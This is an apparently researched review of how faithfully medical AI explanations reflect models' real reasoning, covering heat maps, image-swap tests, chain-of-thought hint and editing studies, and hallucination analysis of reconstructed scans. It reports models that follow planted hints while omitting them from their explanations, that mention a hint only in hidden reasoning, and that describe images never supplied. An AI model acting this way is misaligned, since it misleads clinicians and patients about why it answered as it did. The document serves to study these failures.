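The same calculation could score entries in a patient's record. If the token "2.5" had a probability of 0.9 with the creatinine result and 0.3 without it, the result would contribute about 1.1 to the score. But if the note already contains "creatinine 1.7, so all three criteria apply", the model can take the value from its own earlier sentence. Removing the result from the record may then barely change the probability of the dose token, and will instead lower the probability of the earlier "1.7".

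### Heat maps under test

A convincing heat map that highlights the diseased part of a lung might look the same if the model had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 on image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether its heat maps changed. They also trained networks on images with randomly reassigned labels and compared their heat maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

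Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, producing nearly the same maps for a ruined network as for a working one. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised many layers, the signs of the scores were scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model in some way.

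*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped findings. These results matter for anyone using heat maps to locate disease, but they are weaker evidence about whether the maps faithfully show what the model relied on. A model may have relied on something other than the disease, in which case a faithful map would also miss the disease.

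Measures of map quality also disagree with each other. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested maps on chest X-rays by revealing the highlighted parts of an image first and tracking the model's prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and a random mask scored 0.683, yet Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those of methods that scored higher. The paper advises caution in using the measure.

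Xiong and colleagues tried to establish what a model relied on before testing any maps. They asked six open vision-language models whether a chest X-ray showed a finding that experts had marked on it. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region, and did not change it when the editor altered the rest of the image. Depending on the model and dataset, only 1.4% to 20.3% of questions passed. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered about 85% of one dataset's questions correctly, but only 3% met all three conditions. The questions asked only about findings that were present, so a model that usually says yes would do well without using the image. Some questions probably also failed because the editor did not fully remove the finding.

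The researchers tested 11 existing attribution methods and one of their own, MedFocus, on the cases that passed. MedFocus blacks out each of 11 anatomical regions in turn and reports the one with the largest effect. The table gives some of the results for direct answers on the ImaGenome dataset. Overlap is the area that the highlighted and marked regions share, divided by the total area they cover.

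| Method | Overlap | Highlighted area that was in the marked region | Marked region that was highlighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout (combines weights across layers) | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Occlusion (blanks small patches) | 22% | 60% | 37% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 45% | 81% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 65% | 80% |

Gradient-weighted attention found the whole marked region by highlighting nearly everything. MedFocus did clearly better, but its anatomical regions come from ImaGenome, which may have helped it on that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions were much smaller, MedFocus reached only 15%, against 14% for occlusion. The study also covers only correct answers, because nobody can mark in advance which region should explain a wrong one. It is therefore unknown how well any of these methods works on wrong answers, which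 are the ones an investigator would most want a map for.

### Blank scans and other patients' scans

A much coarser ablation removes the whole scan. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and put them to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. Over 60% of the time on average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt. Adding instructions that evaluators commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

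The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images they had not provided, such as skin photographs and heart tracings, repeating each request 200 times. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a clinic's photograph failed to upload without an error message, a model like this might still report cancer.

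Models also answered many test questions correctly without the images. Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy without images averaged 70% to 80% of accuracy with them, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images. The team then trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

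These results are stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the models. A question's wording and its image may each be enough for the right answer, just as any two criteria are enough for the lower apixaban dose. In that case, removing the image doesn't change the answer, even if the model uses the image whenever it is there. Asadi and colleagues accept that models sometimes use images. They propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer correctly without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark was 61.5% before this removal and 15.4% on the remaining questions. The method itself causes part of that drop, because it removes questions that GPT-5.1 had answered correctly without the image and would probably also have answered correctly with it.

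Substituting another patient's scan is more informative, because the image may then contradict what the wording suggests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on 400 medical questions with real, blank and swapped images. The original version answered 56.5% correctly and changed its answer for 48.2% of questions when the image changed. A version trained further on medical images, with rewards for correct answers, was right slightly more often (58.8%) but changed its answer less often (39.8%), so accuracy can apparently rise while use of the image falls.

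Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the further-trained version ignored the image entirely for the other 60.2% of questions. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both patients have normal livers, a model that examines each scan carefully will give the same answer twice. The most striking result is that, on pathology questions, a version trained only on text scored higher with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). This result is also uncertain, because with 100 questions the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. It is more worrying that 38% to 43% of responses described something in the image but gave an answer that didn't change when the image was swapped.

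The follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced the original image with the most similar-looking one available. This lowered the models' accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Two chest X-rays are more alike than two holiday photographs, so the medical swap may have been a milder change, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Zafar and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for changing its answer when the image changed. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 points, but when they scrambled the images, it kept its answer 70% of the time, up from 52% before the training, so the reward did not make the model more sensitive to this other kind of change.

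For a single patient, a clinic could run the same request with the real scan, with no scan, and with a few scans that clearly show something else. If the report stayed the same, that would be a strong warning that the model may not be using the scan. If the report changed, the clinic would know that the scan mattered, but not which part mattered or whether the model had interpreted it correctly. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* describes a more precise test, in which software edits out the features that a model's explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. It found substantial gaps between the explanations and what affected the answers on 120 everyday images. Using the method on scans would first require a reliable way to edit them.

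### False hope or useful audit

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that methods like these cannot support decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation of a model's performance instead. Clinicians have to guess what the model found in a highlighted area, and they tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. Babic and colleagues made a similar case in *Science* that year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they compared the supposed benefits of explainable AI to "fool's gold" and warned of "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model.

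Examining many heat maps together can reveal when a model relies on features unrelated to disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a type of classifier that many groups had reported as highly accurate. On images from other hospitals, it lost half its predictive performance. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the small markers that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows and image edges. The markers differed in style between the sources of the positive and negative images. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted accordingly, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

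External validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues favour, would have caught much of this problem, but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position in the image, carry over from one hospital's data to another's, so a model can pass an external test for the wrong reasons. The two papers are otherwise compatible, because Ghassemi and colleagues objected to using one map for one patient, not to examining many maps together, which can reveal general patterns in a model's behaviour.

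It is less clear whether heat maps can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps could confirm reliance on the tag or the stripes if the investigator already knew to test for them, but they were less effective for the blur and sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. In an experiment with 200 people, those who had not been warned about possible shortcuts could not detect the faulty models with any of the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure detection and argues that some methods may succeed after all. Once someone suspects a marker or a tag, swapping it and rerunning the model is a more direct test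 than any heat map.

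## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Written reasoning can include explicit rules, which heat maps and Shapley values cannot express because they only give each input a score. For example, a pharmacist could quickly check a written rule for apixaban against the drug's label.

When asked, current models readily summarise a case, list the possible diagnoses and give the findings for and against each one, much as a doctor would. The hope is that physicians can use this written reasoning to check a model's recommendation as they would a trainee's. At a minimum, a false statement in the reasoning is a warning that the answer may also be wrong, whether or not the model used that reasoning to reach it. A more ambitious hope is that the text shows how the model reached the answer.

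*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning "decorative" if it had no effect on the answer. It uses "unfaithful" for the stronger charge that the reasoning misdescribes what did produce the answer. In the earlier apixaban example, which comes from a different Xu, the model cites all three criteria but really lowers the dose for everyone over 80, so its reasoning is unfaithful. If a model had applied the criteria and reached 2.5 mg before writing anything, the same text would be decorative but true.

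Reasoning can also determine the answer and still mislead the reader. A colleague's mistaken comment in the record might lead the model to write that the patient's kidney function is normal, and that sentence might then lead it to answer 5 mg. The reader would see a step that affected the answer, but not the comment that caused the mistake. Researchers look for such omissions by planting hints, and they edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer.

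### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In a hint test, researchers add a cue that points to one of the answers, select the cases where the model followed it, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Because they planted the cue, they know one cause of the answer to check the reasoning against.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They either gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or they attributed an answer to an authority figure. The models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that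 mentioned it, so a long explanation may still leave out what influenced the answer.

Young then ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions, most of them not medical. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer obtained without authorisation. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on a model's family and training than on its size, so low rates are not inevitable. The rates also depended on the grading method, as three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

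*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the main medical version of the test. It gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a line stating that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when that option was wrong.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
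| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

A reader of Claude's explanations would have learned about the hint about half the time, although Claude followed hints about as often as ChatGPT and Gemini did. A physician reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would have seen medical reasons for a wrong answer, but not a major cause of it.

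The hint in this experiment was unusually blunt, and developers train these models to take account of what users tell them. A user who types a hint also knows about it. A wrong diagnosis that someone copied into the record years ago, and that the clinician has not noticed, would be more worrying. Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints, so their rates may not apply to that case. One subtle cue rarely misled their models, which wrongly chose option B for the next question only 1% to 2% of the time when B was the correct answer to every worked example. This differs from what Turpin and colleagues found with older models, perhaps because newer ones are more robust or because the exam questions were easy for them.

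Explanations of scans have the same problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text and images in questions about chest X-rays and scored the explanations of six models. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits the cues that influenced the answer. Open-source models scored 1.4%, though some answered as accurately as the proprietary models. The automatic attribution scores agreed well with radiologists' ratings. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model that acknowledged a cue did not necessarily base its explanation on the scan.

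### Reasoning that users do not see

A reasoning model writes its reasoning and then an answer to the user, which often includes a short explanation. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both texts for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
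| --- | --- |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of these cases, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer did not. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is the extreme example. Hint-related words appeared in its reasoning in 93% of cases and in none of its 819 answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledgement in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. How often a model appears to acknowledge hints can therefore depend heavily on whether the investigator reads its reasoning or only its answers.

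The method probably exaggerates how much the reasoning acknowledges the hints. For some hints, a word such as "source" or "pattern" counted as a reference, and a model can write "the professor suggests B" without indicating that this affected its choice. The reasoning is also much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain a matching word. Some of the models would have chosen the same wrong option without any hint, so there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases. These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they can hardly explain a difference as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

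Young suggests that training may be responsible. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, the model may learn to leave a suspicious-looking reference out of the answer while still using it in the reasoning. The experiment did not vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis.

Products differ in how much of a model's reasoning a clinician can read. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 show all of it. When OpenAI launched its o1 models in 2024, it showed users only a summary, and Anthropic and Google introduced summaries for their reasoning models in 2025. A summary is also generated text and can leave things out. For example, it might omit the one sentence that refers to a colleague's note because that sentence seemed unimportant next to several paragraphs of physiology.

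This also affects how to read the medical hint test. Afolabi and colleagues examined the explanations that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave with their answers, but not any lengthier reasoning the models had generated beforehand. Users would have seen almost no acknowledgement of the hints, but the hidden text may have mentioned them more often.

### Changing the evidence in the question

A model's reasoning usually cites findings from the case. If those findings led to the answer, changing them should sometimes change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked their three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from it. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and reran the question. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

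The researchers describe this as removing steps of the reasoning, and conclude that the steps often do not drive the answer. But they blanked out text in the question, and the model wrote new reasoning each time, so the experiment did not alter the reasoning directly. The method is an ablation of the input, and it has the same difficulty with redundant causes as single ablation in the apixaban example. One of their questions describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, and offers five diagnoses. A doctor who recognised Chediak-Higashi syndrome from these findings would still recognise it without the silver hair, but could truthfully cite the hair as a reason when it was present.

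Another result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it first appears. When a quotation was removed, the share of ChatGPT's wrong answers that became right was 28 percentage points higher than the share of its right answers that became wrong. However, ChatGPT had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 54 points. Some of those wrong answers might also have changed if the researchers had simply asked again, because the models ran at their default settings, under which answers can vary between runs, and wrong answers are often less certain.

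Xu and colleagues rewrote the evidence instead of blanking it, in a much larger study of 14 models and about 364,000 generated responses. They changed a patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), or reversed a word for severity. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug.

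For 11 open models, they recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. They reported the first and last figures below, and the other two are calculated from their totals.

| Reasoning mentioned the edit | Answer changed | Share of edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 72.9% |
| No | Yes | 16.6% |
| Yes | No | 7.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.9% |

The researchers treat the first row as their main measure of a disconnect between reasoning and evidence. It does not seem to depend on exact wording, since the figure was 74.3% when a language model judged whether the reasoning reflected the edit in any form. They could not calculate the measure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had stored only those models' answers.

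It is less clear that the first row measures unfaithfulness. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the answer usually did not need to change. Reasoning can also be accurate without mentioning facts the model did not use. Changing the patient's sex in the apixaban case, for example, would not change the dose, because sex is not one of the criteria, so the reasoning could properly ignore the change. The mountain sickness example is different because the model discussed a condition that the question no longer mentioned.

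The second row, where the edit changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it, is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the text as an explanation. Meditron-7B, a medical model, changed its answer without mentioning the edit 52.5% of the time, even though it had the lowest, and seemingly best, rate on the researchers' main measure (25.6%). Some of these changes may be reactions to new wording rather than medical content, since the models changed their answers about as often after edits that left the clinical facts alone. Even so, a reader could not have learned from the reasoning why the answer had changed. The two clinicians agreed that 10 of 75 altered answers were harmful, including one that classed a patient with signs resembling sepsis as non-urgent after a change in age or sex.

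In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options rather than the case. They took exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. All six models had instructions to reason step by step, yet their accuracy fell by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

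Even a model that reasoned through the case might do worse on the altered questions, because recognising the right treatment in a list is easier than being sure that every treatment on the list is wrong. Doctors might also do worse. Bedi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that such a model would have done equally well because the medicine was the same. The experiment did not examine the written reasoning, but it suggests that many correct answers to the original questions depended partly on seeing a familiar option. That cause is unlikely to appear in any model's explanation of a diagnosis.

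### Changing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning affects the answer by editing the reasoning and leaving the question unchanged. They cut the model's reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence, removed the final answer, and let the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models, and for seven models it was slightly higher with the edited reasoning.

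Cutting the reasoning short also had little effect. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 each gave their original answer after at least one such cut in 93% of cases. These models produce much longer reasoning than the others, but most of the later text was unnecessary for the answer. They may have settled on an answer early in the reasoning, or worked it out again from the question, which was still in the input.

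Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, got a very different result with two small vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. Each model answered 1,000 questions about radiology images and wrote a justification for each answer. The main results cover the roughly half of the questions that had a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. Another language model changed one clinical detail in each justification, such as which side a finding was on or whether it was present, and recorded the answer that the altered text implied. The researchers kept only the edits that implied a different answer from the original.

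This is essentially the test proposed earlier for the apixaban assessment, and the score is the share of edits after which the model gives the answer the edit implies. The researchers either put the altered text in the prompt under the label "Evidence" or replaced the model's own reasoning with it. In the second case, the model only had to continue from the text with an answer.

| Condition | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
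| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered text labelled as evidence: answer followed it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Altered text in place of the model's reasoning: answer followed it | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, for edits about whether a finding was present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| The same, for edits about left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| Reasoning reworded with no clinical change: answer changed | 3.3% | 0.5% |

When the altered text replaced their own reasoning, both models usually gave the answer it implied. Rewording alone had almost no effect, so for these models and questions, the content of the reasoning affected the answer.

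The position of the altered text affected the model's answers more than any description of its source. LLaVA-Med followed the text 73.5% of the time when it was put in place of the model's own reasoning, but only 16.0% of the time when the prompt introduced it as "Your own earlier finding". A researcher who tried only the second method would have concluded that the model barely used its reasoning.

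The poor results for left and right are a practical concern, because a mistake about the side can lead to surgery on the wrong side of the body. If a model writes "left" and then answers as though it had written "right", a radiologist cannot rely on the written reasoning to show which side the model used. The researchers had only 29 suitable left-right edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, so the exact rates are uncertain.

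The high scores are also limited evidence of how the models reached their answers. LLaVA-Med's justifications averaged about 11 words and MedGemma's about 30. A typical one says that the heart appears enlarged, when the question may well have been whether the heart is enlarged. Reversing that sentence reverses the answer itself, so a model that then answers "no" is only being consistent with the text it was given. The test also does not examine where the written finding came from. A model could write "enlarged" because the wording of the question suggested it, then base its answer faithfully on that sentence without having used the scan.

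### Why the results differ

Bhowal and colleagues reversed a fact so that the reasoning implied a different answer. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy after edits that mostly damaged the reasoning without making it imply a different answer. Even a model that followed its reasoning perfectly would keep its answer after someone inserted a neutral sentence or swapped two steps, because the reasoning would still support that answer. Accuracy could therefore stay level after such edits even if the reasoning affected the answers. It can also stay level while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

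The length of the reasoning probably matters too. The open models in the larger study typically wrote about 160 words, enough to state the same conclusion several times, so deleting one sentence removes little information. An 11-word justification usually has only one statement to edit, and nothing else in the text contradicts the new version.

The models also differed in what they could use besides their written reasoning. An exam question gives all the facts in words, and a model can often recall the answer directly. A scan is harder for a small vision-language model to interpret. LLaVA-Med answered only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, not far above chance, so it had little other evidence to weigh against a confident statement in its own text. When the researchers replaced the scan with a plain grey image, both models followed the text more often, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med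 and 12.4 for MedGemma. This suggests that a model relies more on written statements when it has less other evidence. If so, a stronger model might follow its written reasoning less often on easy questions because it can answer them without it.

The age and size of the models tested limit both studies. Most of the open models that Xu and colleagues tested have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Their results for reasoning-trained models do not clearly show whether newer training helps. The model derived from DeepSeek-R1 registered edits to the question more often than most, but damaged reasoning affected its accuracy as little as it affected that of the other models.

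Written reasoning can influence an answer, sometimes strongly, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether it did in a given case. In their October 2026 review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues called faithfulness the weakest area and identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that had tested it by ablation.

### Tasks that need written steps

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that most of these experiments use questions that a model can answer without it. A model that recalls the drug for mountain sickness does not need to use the text it writes. But a model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a long enough problem cannot be solved in a single pass. The model then has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text must contain at least part of the real computation. Young cites two works that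 fit this view. Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of written reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks, and Baker and colleagues argued that reasoning can be informative enough for monitoring a model even when it is not perfectly faithful.

Many medical tasks do not seem to need written reasoning, or at least models do not benefit from it. Xu and colleagues compared nine open models with and without instructions to reason step by step. Answering directly was more accurate by a median of 0.4 percentage points, and some models did more than 10 points worse with reasoning. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison of 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text, such as classifying notes and extracting information. Asking for reasoning made 82 of the models worse. The strongest models lost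 little (2.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o), and the weakest lost the most.

These results support the reply in one respect, because they suggest that the exam questions were a poor test of whether written reasoning affects the answer. They are less encouraging for clinicians. If a model can extract a diagnosis from a discharge letter without writing any steps, the steps it writes on request may not contribute to its answer. The same is true of much routine clinical work.

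A calculation would be a fairer test. Many drug doses depend on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear waste from the blood. For a man with the same age, weight and creatinine as the patient in the apixaban case, the usual formula gives

$$\frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}} = \frac{58 \times 58}{72 \times 1.7} \approx 27 \text{ mL/min}$$

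Suppose a drug's dose is halved when estimated creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. An investigator would first confirm that the model usually gets such problems wrong when it has to answer immediately, then change the first intermediate result in its reasoning, 140 − 82 = 58, to 68 and let the model continue. If the written calculation determines the dose, the estimate should rise to 32 and the model should recommend the full dose. If the model still recommends the half dose, it either corrected the error, which its text should then mention, or obtained the dose in some other way. None of the medical experiments described here chose its questions by first checking that the model needed written reasoning to answer them.

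Difficult diagnoses may be another task of this kind. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) studied the open-ended reasoning of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Patel examined whether a model reasons in a similar way about similar cases, as experienced doctors are thought to do, but did not intervene on the reasoning. Software converted 750 pieces of reasoning into diagrams that linked findings to diagnoses, and Patel compared the diagrams on a scale from 0 to 1.

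Diagrams of the models' reasoning had an average similarity of 0.475 for clinically similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones. Two diagrams made from the same piece of reasoning scored 0.825, so the measure could detect similarity. The models' reasoning therefore showed no stable pattern for a condition such as kidney disease. But almost all of the score came from the general shape of the diagrams, and the part that measured medical content was unreliable, scoring only 0.43 when the same reasoning was processed twice. Patel also had no diagrams of doctors' reasoning for comparison. Diagrams of two specialists' reasoning about different kidney patients might not have been very similar either.

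Inconsistent reasoning can still be faithful, because a model might really approach similar cases in different ways. But inconsistency makes the written reasoning less useful to a hospital, which would learn little from checking one kidney case about how the model will reason on the next.

None of these experiments includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so the findings may not hold for current systems. The rates of acknowledgement in Young's first study differed by 50 percentage points between models, which is a good reason not to assume that new models resemble old ones. Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat the most informative test on the leading commercial models. Bhowal and colleagues placed altered text where the model's own reasoning would normally be, which they note requires openly available weights.

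## Medical images that a model generates or reconstructs

A model that recommends a drug dose can write down reasons, though they may not be the real ones. An image comes without any. A radiologist who sees a small bright spot on a reconstructed brain scan needs to know whether it came from the patient's body or from what the model learned about other people's bodies, not why the model chose that shade of grey. For reconstructed scans, mathematics gives part of the answer.

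### What the scanner fixes

An MRI scanner records wave patterns of different widths and directions, and software adds them up to form an image. Recording fewer patterns shortens the scan, and a model then fills in what is missing. In *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, Haller (2025) includes shorter waiting lists and less blurring from movement among the benefits, and considers the approach suitable for basically all body regions and diseases. In CT, the usual aim is to reduce radiation, which makes the image noisier.

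To a good approximation, both kinds of scan follow the same equation:

$$y = Hx + n$$

Here $x$ is the true image as a list of pixel values, $H$ is a matrix that describes what the scanner records, $n$ is noise and $y$ is the measurement. If the scanner takes fewer measurements than there are pixels, many different images fit the same $y$.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner records only their sum, which is 10. Ignoring noise, (5, 5) fits the measurement, and so does (9, 1). They differ by (4, −4), a pattern that adds up to zero and therefore leaves no trace in the measurement. The patterns that a scanner cannot record make up the null space of $H$. Any image splits into a measured component and a null component:

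$$x = \underbrace{H^{+}Hx}_{\text{measured}} + \underbrace{(I - H^{+}H)x}_{\text{null}}$$

The pseudoinverse matrix $H^{+}$ turns a measurement into the image that fits it without adding anything from the null space. For two pixels that sum to 10, it gives (5, 5). If a model outputs (9, 1), the measurement determined the (5, 5), and the (4, −4) came from the model's prior, which is what the model learned in training about how scans usually look. The prior may well be right, and the left pixel may be brighter in most patients, but this patient's measurement contains no evidence for or against that difference.

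A real scanner may also record a pattern so faintly that noise hides it. Suppose a second measurement captured 1% of the difference between the two pixels. For (9, 1) it would read 0.08, which noise of 0.1 could hide. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) includes such patterns in a "generalized" null space, so the same split also covers low-dose CT, where noise is the main problem.

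This comes closer to a faithful account of an output than any heat map does, because it follows from how the scanner works. But it can't divide the image into areas that came from the patient and areas that were invented, because each pixel in the example contains some of both components. A wave pattern that an MRI scanner skipped also runs across the whole image.

### Maps of the errors

Bhadra and colleagues use the split to define two hallucination maps. The measurement-space map compares the measured component of the model's image with what the scanner's data support. The null-space map compares the null component with the true one, but is zero wherever the model supplied nothing. The table gives both maps for a patient whose true values are (9, 1).

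| Model's image | Measurement-space map | Null-space map | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 7) | (0, 0) | (−6, 6) | (−6, 6) |
| (10, 4) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−4, 4) |

In the last row, the model has omitted the bright pixel, which might have been a lesion, and both maps are blank. By this definition, an image that adds nothing contains no hallucinations, however much it leaves out. Bhadra and colleagues acknowledge that such an image can still contain artefacts.

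The maps were tested on simulated MRI with two-thirds of the data missing. On images of adult brains, a neural network trained on 2,500 such images did better than two methods that use no training images. On scans of children with epilepsy, it lost that advantage and false structures appeared. The children's scans also came from different machines, so age may not have been the only cause. One false structure in an adult image appeared with all three methods. It came from measurement errors, and the null-space map correctly left it out.

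The null-space map requires the true image, which a hospital doesn't have when it needs the model. Researchers can calculate the map because they start from a full scan and remove some of the data.

### Checks without the true image

The measurement-space map needs only the model's image, the scanner's data and $H$. It is a form of data-consistency check, which tests whether the scanner would have recorded the same data if the model's image were correct. The image (10, 4) fails because it adds up to 14 instead of 10. A failure is good evidence that the model has overridden the patient's data, or that $H$ describes the scanner badly. But (9, 1), (5, 5) and (3, 7) all pass, so passing shows very little about whether a detail in the null space is correct. Some reconstruction methods enforce consistency, so their images pass by design. Outsiders may be unable to run the check, since even developers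 may lack the scanner's matrix, as Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proposes a more useful test for a single suspicious detail. The user picks a replacement, such as normal tissue where the image shows a cyst, removes whatever part of the change the scanner would have recorded, and blends the rest into the image. If the new image looks realistic and the cyst has gone, both versions fit the measurement equally well. If the result looks wrong, the data constrain that detail. The user can also add a tumour this way to check whether the model could have missed one. The test requires a known, linear $H$ and someone who can think of the right alternative, so it suits a radiologist with a specific doubt better than routine screening.

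An investigator can also check a diffusion model's reconstruction by running the model repeatedly on the same measurement with different starting noise. If the runs give two pixels the values (9, 1), (5, 5) and (6, 4), each pixel's value is uncertain but their sum is not. If a spot on a real scan appears in 12 of 20 images, the measurement does not determine whether the spot is there, and a radiologist who received only one of those images could not tell that it is uncertain.

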